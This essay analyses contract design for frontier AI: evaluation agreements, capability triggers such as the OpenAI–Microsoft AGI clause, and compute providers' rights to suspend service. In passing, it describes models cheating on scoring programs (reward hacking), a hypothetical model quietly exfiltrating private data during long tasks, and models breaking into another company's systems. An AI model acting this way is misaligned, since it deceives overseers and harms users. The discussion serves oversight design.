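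They assume that each party feels entitled to the best outcome the contract permits. Suppose a good is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the seller nothing to make. If the contract leaves the price open, the buyer feels entitled to a price of 0 and the seller to a price of 100. At any price p, the buyer feels shortchanged by p and the seller by 100 − p, so their grievances add up to 100. If each unit of grievance leads to shading that costs the other side 0.3, the two lose 30 in total, which they could avoid by fixing the price at signing.

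But a fixed price can prevent a worthwhile deal. In another of Hart and Moore's examples, the buyer's value and the seller's cost may both be low (9 and 0) or both high (20 and 10), or the value may be high and the cost low (20 and 0). A fixed price of 9 rules out the deal when both are high, which wastes a gain of 10. A range from 9 to 10 permits a deal in every case, but the parties quarrel over the difference of 1 when the value is high and the cost is low. If that case has a probability of 80% and shading again costs 0.3 per unit of grievance, the expected loss from quarrels is only 0.24, so the range is better once the chance that both are high exceeds 2.4%.

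In an evaluation, a resentful developer could answer questions slowly or send an engineer who does not know the system. A resentful evaluator could run the agreed tests but ignore an odd result that would take another week to investigate. Either would be hard to prove. The theory also casts doubt on Maskin and Tirole's challenge procedure, because the parties compare what they get with every outcome the procedure allows, including those that never occur.

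Hart and Moore expect parties to fix the terms on which they disagree most sharply, such as price, and to leave open those on which they disagree less. In an evaluation agreement, the parties would fix the fee and the right to publish, and could leave the choice of test methods open.

Experimental evidence supports the theory. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), in *Contracts as Reference Points—Experimental Evidence*, found significant shading under flexible contracts and much less under rigid ones. Erlei and Reinhold, in *To Choose or Not to Choose*, point out that the sellers lost money by delivering low quality, so they had no material reason to do it. Erlei and Reinhold also mention a check in which narrowing the range of possible price increases reduced low-quality deliveries.

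But rigid terms seem to prevent resentment only when competition has set them. *Contracts, Reference Points, and Competition*, by the same experimenters, found that a contract no longer worked as a reference point when its terms were set without competition. Few evaluators can test the most advanced models and few developers build them, so a fixed term in their agreements may prevent less resentment than the original experiment suggests.

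Naming one event in a contract can also make others harder to deal with. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart imagine parents who pay a nanny $15 an hour and consider adding a late fee of $30. If they later need her on a weekend, she may expect $30 while they expect to pay $15. Without the late fee, they might have agreed more easily. An agreement that grants five extra days of testing for hacking abilities could cause the same dispute over an ability it does not mention. In their formal model, leaving an event out helps only if the event covers several situations and the parties have similar ideas of a fair split. The risk of such disputes is a reason to write down how the parties will handle unlisted abilities, but a weak reason to omit a known danger, since the people at risk are often outside the contract.

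### Fixing the process and leaving the substance open

Gilson, Sabel and Scott (2009), in *Contracting for Innovation*, studied companies that develop products together without knowing what the product will be. Their cases include the tractor maker Deere and its supplier Stanadyne, and the drug companies Warner-Lambert and Ligand. The parties promise to meet, share information about progress and review at set points whether and how to continue, but they do not promise a particular result. If their representatives cannot agree, the question goes to more senior managers on both sides.

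A court can enforce these duties because it can check whether a meeting took place or a report arrived. The process also discourages opportunism, because each company learns how capable and reliable the other is and would lose that knowledge by switching partners. *The Law and Economics of Incomplete Contracts* makes the related point that simple contracts leaving matters to later renegotiation depend on reputation, repeated dealings and reciprocity.

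The comparison with AI evaluation is limited because Deere and its supplier both profit if the part works, whereas an evaluator's best work may delay the developer's product. An evaluation contract therefore has to rely more on formal duties and less on goodwill.

A short contract limits how long an outdated term can do damage, but it gives the developer frequent chances to drop an evaluator that reports bad news. Scheduled reviews let the parties update the terms without waiting for someone to complain.

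The developer should have to disclose new abilities between reviews. The parties can draft this duty without predicting those abilities if they tie it to an event inside the company. For example, once staff report an ability to management as new and relevant to safety, the developer could have five days to tell the evaluator. A court can then check the internal report to see whether the duty applied.

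A reopening clause requires the parties to renegotiate stated terms after such a disclosure. By itself it achieves little because, as Hart and Moore note, the usual legal presumption is that either side can walk away from an agreement to agree if the talks fail. The clause therefore needs a default rule that applies until the parties reach a new agreement. It should also limit what they can reopen. The evidence on narrow price ranges suggests letting them change the length and method of testing within stated limits while keeping the fee and publication rights fixed.

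### A chatbot agreement and a model that works for days

A developer and an evaluator sign an eighteen-month agreement to test chatbots. Seven months later, the developer finishes a model that can use a computer and work on a task for three days without supervision. It plans to release the model in six weeks. In 5% of these long tasks, the model copies private data to an outside server, but nobody knows this yet.

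A fixed contract gives the evaluator ten days with one copy of the model and a list of 300 test conversations. The model passes them all. Even if the developer lets the evaluator spend the ten days on long tasks instead, there is time for only three, which gives a 14% chance of seeing the fault at least once. The developer can release the model without breaching the contract.

Under an open contract, the evaluator is entitled to "the access reasonably necessary for an adequate assessment". The evaluator asks for twenty copies at once, which would allow sixty long tasks in nine days and raise the chance of seeing the fault to 95%. The developer replies that it agreed to have a chatbot tested, and offers one copy. An arbitrator might well side with the evaluator, but a ruling could take three months. The developer could also agree to the request and then cooperate slowly. If setup problems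 take six of the nine days, the evaluator completes twenty tasks, and its chance of seeing the fault falls to 64%.

A staged contract starts with the same chatbot tests but adds these terms:

- The developer discloses a new ability within five days, and the parties meet within another seven.
- They have fourteen days to agree on new tests, for which the evaluator may request up to twenty copies of the model. The fee and publication rights stay as they are.
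- Until they agree, the developer may release the model only as a chatbot, and must keep it away from outside networks during internal use.
- If the talks fail, a named expert decides on the tests within thirty days, and the decision is binding.

If the parties reach agreement on the last permitted day, the evaluator can start on day 26 and finish on day 35, a week before the planned release. The restriction on internal use is necessary because a model can do harm before its release, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

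| Contract and conduct | Long tasks tested before release | Chance of seeing the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, with the ten days spent on long tasks | 3 | 14% |
| Open, developer refuses more than one copy | 3 | 14% |
| Open, developer agrees but delays the setup | 20 | 64% |
| Open, developer cooperates fully | 60 | 95% |
| Staged, developer discloses and the parties agree | 60 | 95% |
| Staged, developer conceals the ability and no review falls before release | 3 at most | 14% at most |

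If the developer cooperates, the open contract works as well as the staged one. The staged contract is better when the parties disagree, because it requires the developer to get an agreement or a ruling before selling the model's new ability. This gives the evaluator leverage, which it could abuse. If the restriction costs the developer $2 million a week in lost sales, failed talks would cost it about $8.6 million at most, because the expert must decide within thirty days.

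Concealment is harder to prevent. If reviews take place every three months and a model could be ready at any point between them, there is only about a 46% chance that a review falls within the six weeks before release. The interval between reviews should therefore be shorter than the time between finishing a model and releasing it. Reviewers also need access to the developer's internal test results, or they could review the model on time and still miss the ability.

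Sometimes the developer will not have noticed the capability either and so cannot disclose it. The parties can allow for this by reserving part of every testing period for open-ended work that does not follow a preset list.

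## Clauses that depend on what a model can do

The staged agreement in the chatbot example applies to any new ability the developer discovers. Parties who already know which ability worries them can instead use a capability trigger, a clause that changes their rights or duties once a model has that ability. The clause might give an evaluator more time with a dangerous model, or end a business partner's licence to use the developer's technology.

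### The five parts of a trigger

Imagine an evaluation agreement that gives the evaluator thirty extra days with any model that can do 40 hours of skilled work on its own. Before anyone can apply this clause, the parties have to settle five things:

- the property, or what the model must be able to do (here, complete work that would take a skilled person 40 hours)
- the test, or what evidence shows that the model can do it
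- the decider, or who rules on that evidence
- the consequence, or what changes after the ruling (here, thirty more days of testing before release)
- the default, or what each side may do while they disagree

The contract's default rule on whether the developer may release a model during a dispute is easy to overlook, but it can decide the outcome. A developer allowed to release the model only has to prolong the dispute until launch day. If release must wait, the evaluator can delay a harmless model by raising a weak objection.

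### An exit controlled by OpenAI's board

The best-known capability trigger was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work. It governed Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. In 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and provided computing infrastructure in exchange for access to its technology, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. The contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

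VentureBeat quotes OpenAI's explanation that AGI would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", where IP means intellectual property. This fixed the consequence of reaching AGI, but OpenAI's public explanation included no test for whether a system had reached it. A system that outperformed every lawyer and programmer but could not repair a pipe might or might not qualify, depending on whether "work" in the definition includes manual jobs and whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages.

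The clause left the decision to the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit board. According to *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent*, the clause was meant to keep AGI from commercial exploitation, so a nonprofit board was a natural choice. But OpenAI also stood to gain commercially from leaving the deal. Siegler, a technology commentator, calls this a huge conflict of interest, although he notes that the board had to consult Microsoft.

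OpenAI had reasons not to declare AGI too early, because it relied on Microsoft's money and data centres. But *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* points out that the threat of a declaration could give OpenAI leverage in renegotiating the contract, even if the board never made one.

### A definition based on profit

The next version is known only from press reports. In December 2024, The Information described an undisclosed agreement that the companies had made the year before. According to a summary quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Information attributed this to documents that OpenAI had given to investors.

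The reported condition was the ability to generate the profits, so applying it would require a forecast, even though a sum of money looks much easier to prove than general intelligence. Someone would still have to decide whether a system that had earned $5 billion could earn the other $95 billion. Nothing in the report indicated that OpenAI's board had lost this decision, and later press accounts still described it as the board's.

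The incentive did change. If the report is right, OpenAI could no longer leave merely because a model was impressive, but had to show that the model could earn enough to pay its early investors, including Microsoft, everything they were due. This protected Microsoft's investment but did little for the clause's original purpose. Profit depends on prices, costs and competitors, so a harmless but very popular model might meet the condition when a dangerous one that lost money would not.

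The two companies also disagreed about how close AGI was. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other OpenAI executives believed they could soon declare it, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach it, according to OODA Loop's summary of a press report. By mid-2025, OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure its for-profit arm. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that Microsoft was withholding this approval in order to get the clause removed. Each company thus had a discretionary power it could use as leverage against the other. The talks took nearly a year and were the main obstacle to the restructuring, according to Fortune (2025).

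### An expert panel and fixed end dates

The companies announced a new agreement on 28 October 2025. OpenAI (2025) stated that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The agreement also limited the effects of a declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, even for models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Its rights to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first.

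These dates made a declaration less valuable. In 2019, a declaration would have cut Microsoft off from the new system altogether. Under the 2025 terms, a verified declaration at the start of 2030 would have ended its research rights only a year early. Microsoft's exclusive rights and OpenAI's duty to share revenue with Microsoft would still end only with AGI, although OpenAI would make the payments over a longer period.

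Discretion was now split between OpenAI, which decided when to declare AGI, and the panel, which could reject the declaration. Because the revenue share continued until the panel verified AGI, Microsoft kept receiving it during a dispute, and OpenAI gained nothing from a declaration it could not support.

The definition of AGI remained unsettled, at least publicly. Siegler asked who would sit on the panel and how it could define AGI when the companies could not. The companies' leaders had reservations about the term. As The Decoder noted, Altman had called it "not a super useful term" two months earlier, and Nadella had dismissed the idea of a company awarding itself an AGI milestone.

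On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). They did not give the definition, so outsiders could not tell whether the panel would apply the 2019 wording, the reported profit test or something else.

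The terms were the same, but OpenAI now had more to gain from a declaration. Microsoft remained the exclusive cloud host for OpenAI's stateless APIs, which let other software send requests to a model that keeps no memory of earlier ones. Even such requests that came through the Amazon partnership had to run on Microsoft's cloud, Azure. OpenAI also owed Microsoft a share of its revenue from partnerships with other cloud companies. The more business it did with them, the more it would gain when exclusivity and revenue sharing ended.

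### The companies replace the trigger with dates

Two months later, the companies amended the agreement again. Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", at the same percentage but with a total cap. Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause had ended, and *How Amazon may have pushed Microsoft into backing OpenAI years before ChatGPT*, in The Indian Express, also reported that the new agreement omitted the clause. Microsoft's announcement did not mention AGI or the panel.

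| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of that licence | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, with a total cap |

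The percentage, the end date and the cap were now all fixed, so applying them required no discretion. OpenAI could no longer reduce its payments to Microsoft by declaring AGI. Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026) explained that both companies wanted clearer financial terms and more freedom to make deals with others.

The Information put the cap at $38 billion, but Reuters could not immediately verify the figure, according to Mint's *OpenAI and Microsoft cap revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion*. If the figure is right, the payments could end before 2030. At $9.5 billion a year, for example, OpenAI would reach the cap after four years. The end date would then depend on OpenAI's accounts, which are much easier to check than its progress towards AGI.

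The clause may have failed for reasons other than the difficulty of defining AGI. OpenAI also wanted to restructure, find new partners and possibly sell shares to the public. The companies were mainly dividing money and access to technology, which they could do by setting dates. The original clause was reportedly meant to keep a powerful system out of commercial use, and dates can't do that. An evaluator also can't use dates to identify a dangerous model, so a safety agreement may still need a capability trigger.

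### Measurements that give several answers

Drafters can fix a vague property by replacing it with a number, such as the 40 hours in the clause above. METR publishes a suitable measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. A model cheats when it passes the scoring program's checks without doing the task, for example by finding the expected answer in a file. Under the 40-hour clause, the evaluator would get no extra time with the lowest estimate but thirty extra days with either of the others. If time horizons double every four months, the gap between the lowest and highest estimates represents about a year and a half of progress.

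For example, a model might attempt 100 tasks that would each take a skilled person 40 hours, completing 40 honestly, cheating on 25 and failing 35. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 53% if the evaluator excludes those runs, and 65% if cheating counts as success. The model's time horizon is therefore below 40 hours under the first scoring rule and above it under the other two, even though everyone agrees on what happened in each run.

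How to score cheating depends on the purpose of the clause. A customer who wants to know how much useful work a model can do should count cheating as failure. An evaluator worried about a model escaping human control has reason to count it as success, because getting around a scoring program takes some of the same skills as getting around a security system. Counting cheating as failure would also give the developer a reason to leave it uncorrected, since a model that cheats more would score lower and avoid the extra tests.

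The software around a model can matter just as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day: 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. A contract clause triggered by a score of 90% would apply only with the second setup.

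The foundation uses the standard set-up to compare models, but a safety clause should usually specify the strongest set-up that users could realistically build or buy, because users will not limit themselves to the standard one. The parties can agree on the scoring rule and the set-up at signing, but a later model may cheat in a way the rule does not cover, and someone will then have to decide how to score it.

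### What an expert panel can settle

The parties can leave such questions to expert determination, in which a named third party makes a binding decision on a technical question. The panel in the October 2025 agreement had a similar role, but its design would work poorly in a safety clause.

OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, so the main danger was a false declaration, and a panel that could only confirm or reject declarations was a reasonable safeguard. A safety trigger makes the developer lose time and money, so the main danger is that the developer won't declare that the trigger has been met. A panel that had to wait for that declaration might never meet. The evaluator should therefore be able to start the panel's review, and the panel should be able to demand test results from the developer.

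While the panel considered a declaration of AGI, the existing commercial terms stayed in force. A safety agreement should instead restrict release by default until its panel rules, and it should give the panel a short deadline, as the staged agreement gave its expert.

Having several experts helps less when they rely on the same evidence. If three experts each have an 80% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But if they all rely on the same incomplete records from the developer, they will probably make the same mistake. Access to evidence may therefore matter more than the number of experts.

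A panel can answer "Did the model complete at least half of these tasks without cheating?" or "Could a customer reproduce this set-up?" much more easily than "Is this AGI?", because each member may define AGI differently. The parties can choose the members before they know which answer will favour whom, for example by each naming one expert and letting those two pick a third. In a small field, many candidates will have worked for one side or hope to, so the parties should also agree on which past or future jobs disqualify a member.

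### Triggers that rely on outside events

Other industries avoid many of these disputes by tying contracts to events that neither party controls or judges. Investors in a catastrophe bond lose their money if a stated disaster occurs, and the insurer or government that issued the bond uses it to pay for the damage. Many of these bonds define the disaster by a physical measurement, such as the strength of an earthquake or the air pressure at the centre of a storm. They can pay out quickly because nobody has to add up the losses first.

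An accurate measurement can still fail to reflect the harm done. Jamaica had a $150 million bond, arranged through the World Bank, when Hurricane Beryl damaged the island in July 2024. The storm's air pressure did not fall low enough to meet the bond's terms, so Jamaica received nothing. In October 2025, the stronger Hurricane Melissa met the terms, and the country received the full amount.

Drug companies often tie payments to a regulator's approval. When Bristol-Myers Squibb bought Celgene in 2019, it promised Celgene's shareholders a further $9 a share if American regulators approved three drugs by set dates. One approval came on 5 February 2021, thirty-six days after its deadline, and the shareholders lost payments of about $6.4 billion. A trustee acting for them sued, claiming that Bristol-Myers Squibb had not made the "diligent efforts" it had promised, which the company denied. Nobody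 could dispute the date of approval, so the argument was about whether the company had worked hard enough to meet the deadline.

AI agreements lack a comparable outside event. A developer can adapt its model to a test, while storms do not adapt to a bond's terms. Evaluators such as METR depend on the developer for access, whereas a drug regulator has legal power to demand data. The parties could use some outside events, such as a public report of a serious security breach, but these would often come too late. A catastrophe bond can wait for the storm because it pays for repairs, but a safety trigger should apply before anyone gets hurt.

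### Proxies that miss the danger

The remaining option is a proxy that is easy to prove, such as computing power. The parties can check it from equipment records and bills without agreeing on how intelligent a model is. Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft's models would be subject to computing-power thresholds if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it.

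Critics of proxies object that the facts easiest to prove may have little to do with how dangerous a model is. A developer can make a small model more dangerous by giving it better tools, without using any more computing power in training. The developer can also stay below a threshold on purpose, for example by splitting one training run into two or by not running the test that would trigger the clause. The objection is strong when a proxy alone decides whether a model is safe, as the listed test of 200 requests did.

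It is weaker when the proxy only starts a review. Suppose that 10% of new models are dangerous and that releasing one causes $50 million of harm. A low computing threshold catches 90% of the dangerous models but also 40% of the harmless ones. A high threshold catches 60% of the dangerous models and 5% of the harmless ones. Delaying a release costs $20 million and prevents the harm, while a review costs $1 million.

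| Consequence of crossing the threshold | Expected cost per new model |
|---|---|
| Low threshold, every model above it delayed | $9.5 million |
| High threshold, every model above it delayed | $4.1 million |
| Low threshold, every model above it reviewed and only dangerous ones delayed | $2.75 million |

The last row assumes that the review never makes a mistake. If the review clears some dangerous models but never delays a harmless one, it remains the cheapest option until it misses half of the dangerous models it examines. A low threshold also means the developer has to give up more computing power to avoid a review. A model with little computing power and very good tools can still go unnoticed, so the parties should add other proxies, such as new access to the internet or a sharp rise in cheating during tests. The evaluator should also be able to ask for a review when no proxy applies.

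The parties could rewrite the 40-hour clause so that if a model's time horizon exceeds 40 hours under any of the agreed scoring rules, the developer may not release the model until a panel has answered a short list of questions. The panel would have thirty days to do so. GPT-5.6 Sol would go to review because two of its three readings are above the threshold. The panel would then study the runs in which the model cheated instead of arguing over which reading is correct.

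Choosing a different scoring rule might only postpone that review. Even starting from the lowest reading, 11.3 hours, a time horizon that doubled every four months would pass 40 hours in a little over seven months. During an eighteen-month agreement, most new models could soon exceed the threshold, and the parties would have to raise it or accept a review before every release.

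## Limits on a compute provider's power to suspend or terminate

A compute provider that cuts off service has more immediate power over a developer than any evaluator has, because the developer can usually run its model despite an evaluator's objections but cannot run it without chips. The provider could use this power to stop a dangerous model, but also to demand a higher price or hold back a competitor. Contracts and courts limit such misuse, though most of these limits have no effect if the provider may also terminate the contract without giving a reason.

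### Safety terms in standard cloud contracts

Large cloud companies publish standard terms for customers that do not negotiate their own. These include an acceptable-use policy, which lists what customers may not do. As of 2025, Amazon's policy prohibited illegal activity, attacks on computer systems, incitement to violence and the sexual exploitation of children, among other things. It had no entry on dangerous model capabilities, so a provider worried about a model would have to rely on one of the broader prohibitions.

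Providers also check who their customers are, for example by taking payment details and screening names against sanctions lists, but they promise to look at little else. Amazon's standard agreement barred it from accessing customers' content except to provide the service or comply with the law.

The standard terms gave providers wide powers to suspend service. Amazon could do so immediately if it determined that a customer's use posed a security risk to its services or to anyone else. Google normally asked a customer to correct a breach of its policy and could suspend service if the customer had not done so within 24 hours. In urgent cases, it could suspend service immediately. Both companies could end the agreement for any reason on 30 days' notice.

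Developers that spend billions can negotiate better protection. Infobae, citing Data Center Dynamics' reading of Anthropic's prospectus, reports that most of Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft can be cancelled only if one side commits a serious breach and fails to correct it.

### Providers as gatekeepers

Some researchers want providers to use these powers for public safety. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that providers secure models against theft, keep records of computing use, verify their customers' identities and activities, and enforce rules by restricting access. Airlines and banks already do similar work for governments when they check passengers or report suspicious payments. The case for including compute providers is that advanced models need tens of thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can supply.

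Heim and colleagues argue that providers can use billing records and basic technical data to tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one, and how much computing it has used, without reading the customer's data. Suppose a customer runs 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40% of capacity for 60 days. The provider can work out that the customer has used about 2 × 10²⁶ operations, twice the level at which a 2023 American executive order required developers to report a training run.

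But the provider could not tell from these figures what data the developer used or whether it tested the model for safety. Heim and colleagues accept that providers cannot yet check such details without direct access to the customer's code and data. They hope "confidential computing" will eventually let customers prove particular facts about their work without revealing the rest.

A compute provider's limited view of what its customer is doing is a greater problem once a model is in use, because a request for help with a cyberattack uses the chips in much the same way as a request for help with a spreadsheet. Anthropic's head of computing wrote that the company would use SpaceX's Colossus data centre for inference, which means running finished models, according to *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026).

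A provider may therefore learn of misuse from someone else. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said it had not looked at the customer's content and had relied on its own business records. The case shows that a provider can enforce its terms without reading private data, although journalists had already identified the customer and the suspected misuse.

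Conflicts of interest are harder to manage. Infobae reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as simultaneously its investors, competitors and customers. A competing provider could use even a record of a developer's total computing use to infer when the developer's next model is likely to appear. A provider that may decide for itself which customers are unsafe can also use that power against a rival.

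Heim and colleagues wanted government to define providers' duties in law. The United States has since moved away from that approach. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had completed its proposed rule on identifying foreign cloud customers. For now, private contracts set many of the duties that Heim and colleagues wanted regulation to set, and the provider often both writes and applies the rules.

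### What courts require of a party with discretion

American courts read a duty of good faith into every contract. In an influential 1980 paper, *Breach of Contract and the Common Law Duty to Perform in Good Faith*, the contracts scholar Steven Burton argued that each party gives up certain opportunities by signing, and acts in bad faith if it later uses its discretion to take them back.

For example, a provider leases capacity for two years at $100 million a month under a contract that lets it suspend the customer for a "security risk". The market price then rises to $150 million a month. The provider may suspend the customer if malicious software is spreading from the customer's servers, because the power is meant for such cases. But it breaches the contract if it treats a trivial fault as a security risk so that it can resell the capacity, because it gave up the chance to sell that capacity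 at a higher price when it signed.

Burton's test depends on why the provider acted, which is hard to prove when the provider had both a safety concern and a better offer. Robert Summers, another contracts scholar, thought that good faith had no general meaning of its own and that courts used it to exclude various kinds of bad behaviour. His approach fits the variety of decided cases better, but gives a provider less guidance on what it may do.

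Contracts can also make a right depend on one party's satisfaction. Courts apply a subjective test to matters of taste, so someone who commissions a portrait may refuse it if they honestly dislike it. Courts usually apply an objective test to technical quality, asking whether a reasonable person would have been satisfied.

In *Morin Building Products v. Baystone Construction* (1983), General Motors rejected a factory's aluminium walls because the finish looked uneven in bright sunlight from certain angles. The contract left acceptability strictly to the owner, but the court applied the objective test because the parties probably did not mean to make approval of a factory wall depend on anyone's artistic taste. A court might treat "unsafe use" of computing capacity the same way. A provider that wants its honest opinion to be enough should say so explicitly in the contract, and a developer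 should resist that term.

English law has no general duty of good faith, but it limits contractual discretion. The leading case, *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), concerned a chief engineer who disappeared from a tanker at sea. BP owed his widow a death benefit unless, in its opinion, his own wilful act had caused his death. BP concluded that he had killed himself and refused to pay.

The Supreme Court ruled for the widow by three votes to two. It held that a party with this kind of discretion must reach a rational result by a rational process, which includes considering relevant matters and ignoring irrelevant ones. Suicide was an unlikely explanation, so BP needed stronger evidence than it had. Under the same rule, a provider that may suspend a developer for use that is dangerous "in its opinion" would have to consider the developer's test results and disregard the current price of chips.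 A court might examine a commercial provider less closely than an employer, because some of the judges relied on the special trust between employers and employees.

### An unconditional right to leave

A clearly written right to terminate overrides these rules. In *Carma Developers v. Marathon* (1992), an office lease let the landlord end the tenancy whenever the tenant asked to sublet. When the tenant asked, the landlord ended the lease to collect the higher market rent itself. California's highest court upheld the termination because the duty of good faith does not forbid what a contract expressly permits.

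Burton's account leads to the same result. If a provider has kept the right to leave at any time, it never gave up the chance to sell its capacity to someone else, so it recaptures nothing by leaving. Satisfaction tests do not help the customer either, since the right to leave does not depend on anyone's satisfaction. English judges have distinguished the discretion in *Braganza* from an absolute right. In *Taqa Bratani v RockRose*, a 2020 case about North Sea oil fields, the High Court let the co-owners remove the fields' operator without examining whether their reasons were rational.

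Courts sometimes limit a party's right to terminate. In *Fortune v. National Cash Register* (1977), a Massachusetts court upheld an award to a salesman whose employer had dismissed him to avoid paying commission on a $5 million order. The employer could dismiss him at will, but not to keep money he had already earned. A developer could make a similar argument if a provider took a large advance payment and terminated before delivering the capacity, though courts may protect a company less readily than an employee.

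The duty of good faith also applies until the contract ends. In *Feld v. Henry S. Levy & Sons* (1975), a New York bakery had agreed to sell all its breadcrumbs to one buyer, and either side could cancel on six months' notice. The bakery stopped making crumbs without cancelling, and offered to resume for an extra cent a pound. The court held that it had to continue in good faith until it cancelled properly, unless its losses were more than trivial. Likewise, a provider that can exit on 90 days' notice cannot slow its service during the notice period to force a new price.

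### The SpaceX and Anthropic agreements

Anthropic's 2026 computing agreements with SpaceX allow either company to leave on 90 days' notice. SpaceX had taken over xAI, which develops Grok, a competitor to Anthropic's Claude. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that SpaceX disclosed the exit term in May and said Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in total.

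Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, soon described the deal differently, as a 180-day lease with 90-day notice after that, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term and might need the capacity back if computing became scarce. The following Monday, SpaceX filed an amended prospectus stating that the 90-day exit applied only after an initial three months, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. Three months followed by 90 days' notice comes to about 180 days, which may be what Musk meant.

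The companies expanded and amended the agreements until October. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that Anthropic's prospectus put the maximum at $120.5 billion through 2029, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity. Neither side can cancel during initial periods that end in January 2027 for some of the capacity and March 2027 for the rest. After that, either can cancel with 90 days' written notice. Infobae calculates that the earliest notices would end the agreements in late April and late June 2027.

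The full contracts are harder to examine. In May, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American securities regulator, asked SpaceX how it had considered whether to file the agreement, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026) reports that SpaceX based its argument for not filing the agreements on the 90-day exit. The exit therefore limited both what investors could read and how long Anthropic could count on the capacity.

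### A right to reclaim capacity from a harmful AI

When the deal became public, Musk wrote that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity". Roytburg (2026) notes in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* that the press release did not mention this right and that it was unclear whether the contract did. The terms that Stocktwits, IBTimes UK and Infobae report from SpaceX's and Anthropic's filings include a 90-day exit but no condition about harm. The unfiled text could still include one, but the public evidence for it is Musk's post.

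His wording would leave several questions open if it were a contract term. Suppose a criminal uses Claude to break into a hospital's network, and the hospital has to postpone forty operations. A court might not regard the harm to these patients as harm to "humanity". It would also have to decide whether the AI engaged in the action or only the criminal did, and whether "their AI" includes a copy of Claude running on Amazon's servers. If the attack failed, there might be no harm, and SpaceX would then have to keep supplying computing capacity for a model that could be used to try again.

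The wording also doesn't specify who decides whether harm has happened. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumes that Musk would, and calls this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic. In practice he might, because SpaceX controls the data centre and could switch off the capacity before anyone sued. Legally, however, the right depends on harm having happened, not on SpaceX's opinion that it has. If Anthropic sued, SpaceX would probably have to prove the harm.

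Adding "in SpaceX's opinion" would make proof much easier for SpaceX. Under a subjective test, SpaceX would only have to hold the belief honestly. Under an objective test, it would need a belief that a reasonable provider could share. An English court would also examine how SpaceX reached its opinion. If SpaceX had just received a better offer for the capacity, that would also count against it under Burton's test.

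Suspending or terminating service might not stop the harm. Anthropic keeps ownership of its models and data, according to the filing quoted in *how long is anthropics lease with spacex opinions vary* (2026), and it could move a model to another provider.

### After the lock-in

Once a lock-in period ends, SpaceX does not need to prove or even mention harm. The table assumes that the contract contains Musk's condition and no other relevant right to suspend service.

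| SpaceX's reason for taking back the capacity | During the lock-in | After the lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| It can prove harm to humanity | Immediately | Immediately |
| It suspects harm but cannot prove it | Not allowed | On 90 days' notice |
| Another customer offers more | Not allowed | On 90 days' notice |
| It wants the capacity for Grok | Not allowed | On 90 days' notice |

After the lock-in, proving harm would only let SpaceX skip the 90-day wait to exit. That could matter a great deal if a model were attacking hospitals, since 90 days is far too long to wait in an emergency. In less urgent cases, SpaceX would have little reason to invoke the harm condition, because it might have to defend that decision in court.

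In November, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya suggested that if data centres became scarce, SpaceX could use the exit to raise the price by cancelling and offering Anthropic a new contract at two or three times the current rate, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026). He assumed that newly elected state governors would slow data centre construction. Musk replied that the exit could also work against SpaceX, which would earn less if computing became cheap.

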